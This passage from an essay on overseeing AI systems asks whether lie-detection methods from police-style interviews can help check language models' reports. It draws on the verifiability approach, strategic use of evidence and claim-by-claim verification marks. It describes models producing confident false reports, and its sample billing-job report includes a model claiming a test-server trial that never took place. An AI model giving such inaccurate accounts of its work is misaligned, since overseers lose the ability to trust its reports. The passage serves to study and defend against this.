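Psychologists have studied a similar demand in police-style interviews. The verifiability approach, which Nahari, Vrij and Fisher introduced in 2014, starts from a dilemma that liars face, since detailed accounts sound honest but an investigator may check the details. Liars can get around this by giving details that nobody can check. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* gives the example of a suspect who claims to have been alone in the kitchen during a burglary, which is much harder to check than a claim to have been on the number 25 bus.

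An interviewer using this approach counts the checkable details in a statement. According to *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field, a detail is checkable if it concerns something the interviewee did with or in front of a named person, something a camera recorded, or something that left a trace, such as a receipt or a phone call. In the stronger version, the interviewer first asks for such details and warns that someone may check them. Honest people tend to respond by adding more, while liars do this much less.

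The table gives the difference between honest people and liars in the number of details they give, measured in standard deviations. The last column converts this into the chance that a randomly chosen honest person gives more details than a randomly chosen liar, assuming the counts follow a bell curve. Guessing which of the two is honest would be right 50% of the time.

| Evidence | Difference | Chance |
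|---|---|---|
| Original 2014 experiment, with a warning | 1.14 | 79% |
| Meta-analysis of 20 comparisons | 0.42 | 62% |
| Studies that asked for checkable details | 0.80 | 71% |
| Another meta-analysis, of 28 comparisons | 0.49 | 64% |
| Independent repeat of the 2014 experiment | 0.50 | 64% |
| Same repeat, counting all details, checkable or not | 0.80 | 71% |

*The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso and colleagues, 2021) reports the 0.42, and *Verbal Lie Detection* reports the 0.80 for studies with a request. The other meta-analysis is *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021). Neither meta-analysis found good evidence that liars give more uncheckable details than honest people, although the theory suggests they might.

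Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) independently repeated the experiment in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*. Of 72 participants, roughly half went about their normal business on a university campus and the rest stole an exam. After being warned that an interviewer would check the details, all of them wrote a statement claiming innocence. Honest participants gave an average of 7.2 checkable details and thieves gave 3.8. Without one honest participant who gave 43, the difference was 0.46, with a margin of error that included zero.

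The replication raises several doubts about the method. Counting all details separated the groups better than counting only checkable ones, both in the replication and in the original data. Every earlier published study had at least one of the method's three inventors as an author, and two of the inventors also worked on the meta-analysis by Palena and colleagues. Only 46% of the participants thought anyone was likely to check their statements, so the warning may not have had its full effect. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* reports a smaller effect in studies that gave people an incentive to appear credible, so the method may work less well on models whose training rewards them for sounding right.

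A more basic problem with applying the method to models is that it works, as far as it does, because liars hold back details. In one experiment that *Verbal Lie Detection* describes, liars had to hide only the reason for a mission and could describe everything they had done truthfully, yet they still gave fewer details than honest participants. Language models don't hold back details in this way. The false reports that curl received were full of checkable details. An overseer therefore can't treat checkable details in a model's report as a sign of honesty, and has to check some of them.

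A warning might still work on a model if its training had penalized false details, but training that rewarded guessing provides no such deterrent. None of these experiments tested a warning on a model.

Another interview method, the strategic use of evidence, does compare statements with evidence. The interviewer asks about a person's movements before revealing evidence already in hand, such as security footage from a station. *Verbal Lie Detection* reports that honest people's statements fitted the evidence much better than liars' did, by 1.06 standard deviations across eight studies. An overseer could do the same by withholding part of the billing log and asking the model what that part contains. The model must not have already read it.

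### What the reader can see

Detail helped people when they could see which details were true and misled them otherwise. In the political conversations, nothing showed participants which details were true. The reviewers with three minutes had a passage to check but too little time to search it. In the debates, a program had already done the search. AutoSD's log of real debugger values also fits this pattern, since on the whole it helped reviewers judge patches.

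The experiments compared here differ in many other ways, including the task, the time allowed and whether anyone argued back. The best direct evidence comes from a test by Khan and colleagues, but the judge was a model and the test removed the quotations entirely, not just the marks. A better experiment would give two groups of human overseers the same explanations of bugs, with marks for only one group.

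If the marks do matter, a report on the billing job might look like this.

| Claim | Mark |
|---|---|
| The job looks up the order at line 212 and adds it at line 219 | Confirmed in the code |
| Two workers logged "not in cache" before the first "added to cache" | Confirmed in the log |
| A trial on the test server produced the same duplicates | Contradicted: the record contains no such trial |
| The gap between the two lines caused the duplicates | Not tested |

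The marks make the claim about the trial a reason to distrust the rest of the report, although without them it would probably be the most persuasive part. The most important claim is still untested, and an overseer in a hurry might give it more credit because the lines above it are confirmed. The single advisers in the debate experiments misled people in much the same way, by surrounding a wrong answer with genuine quotations. Another person or model would have to look for evidence that the report leaves out, such as a restart in the scheduler's log.

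The marks, like the log, have to come from something other than the model that wrote the report. Readers may still ignore them. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations even when explicitly instructed not to. Their judge did best with quotations alone, so it may be safer to show an overseer the confirmed details before the model's explanation.
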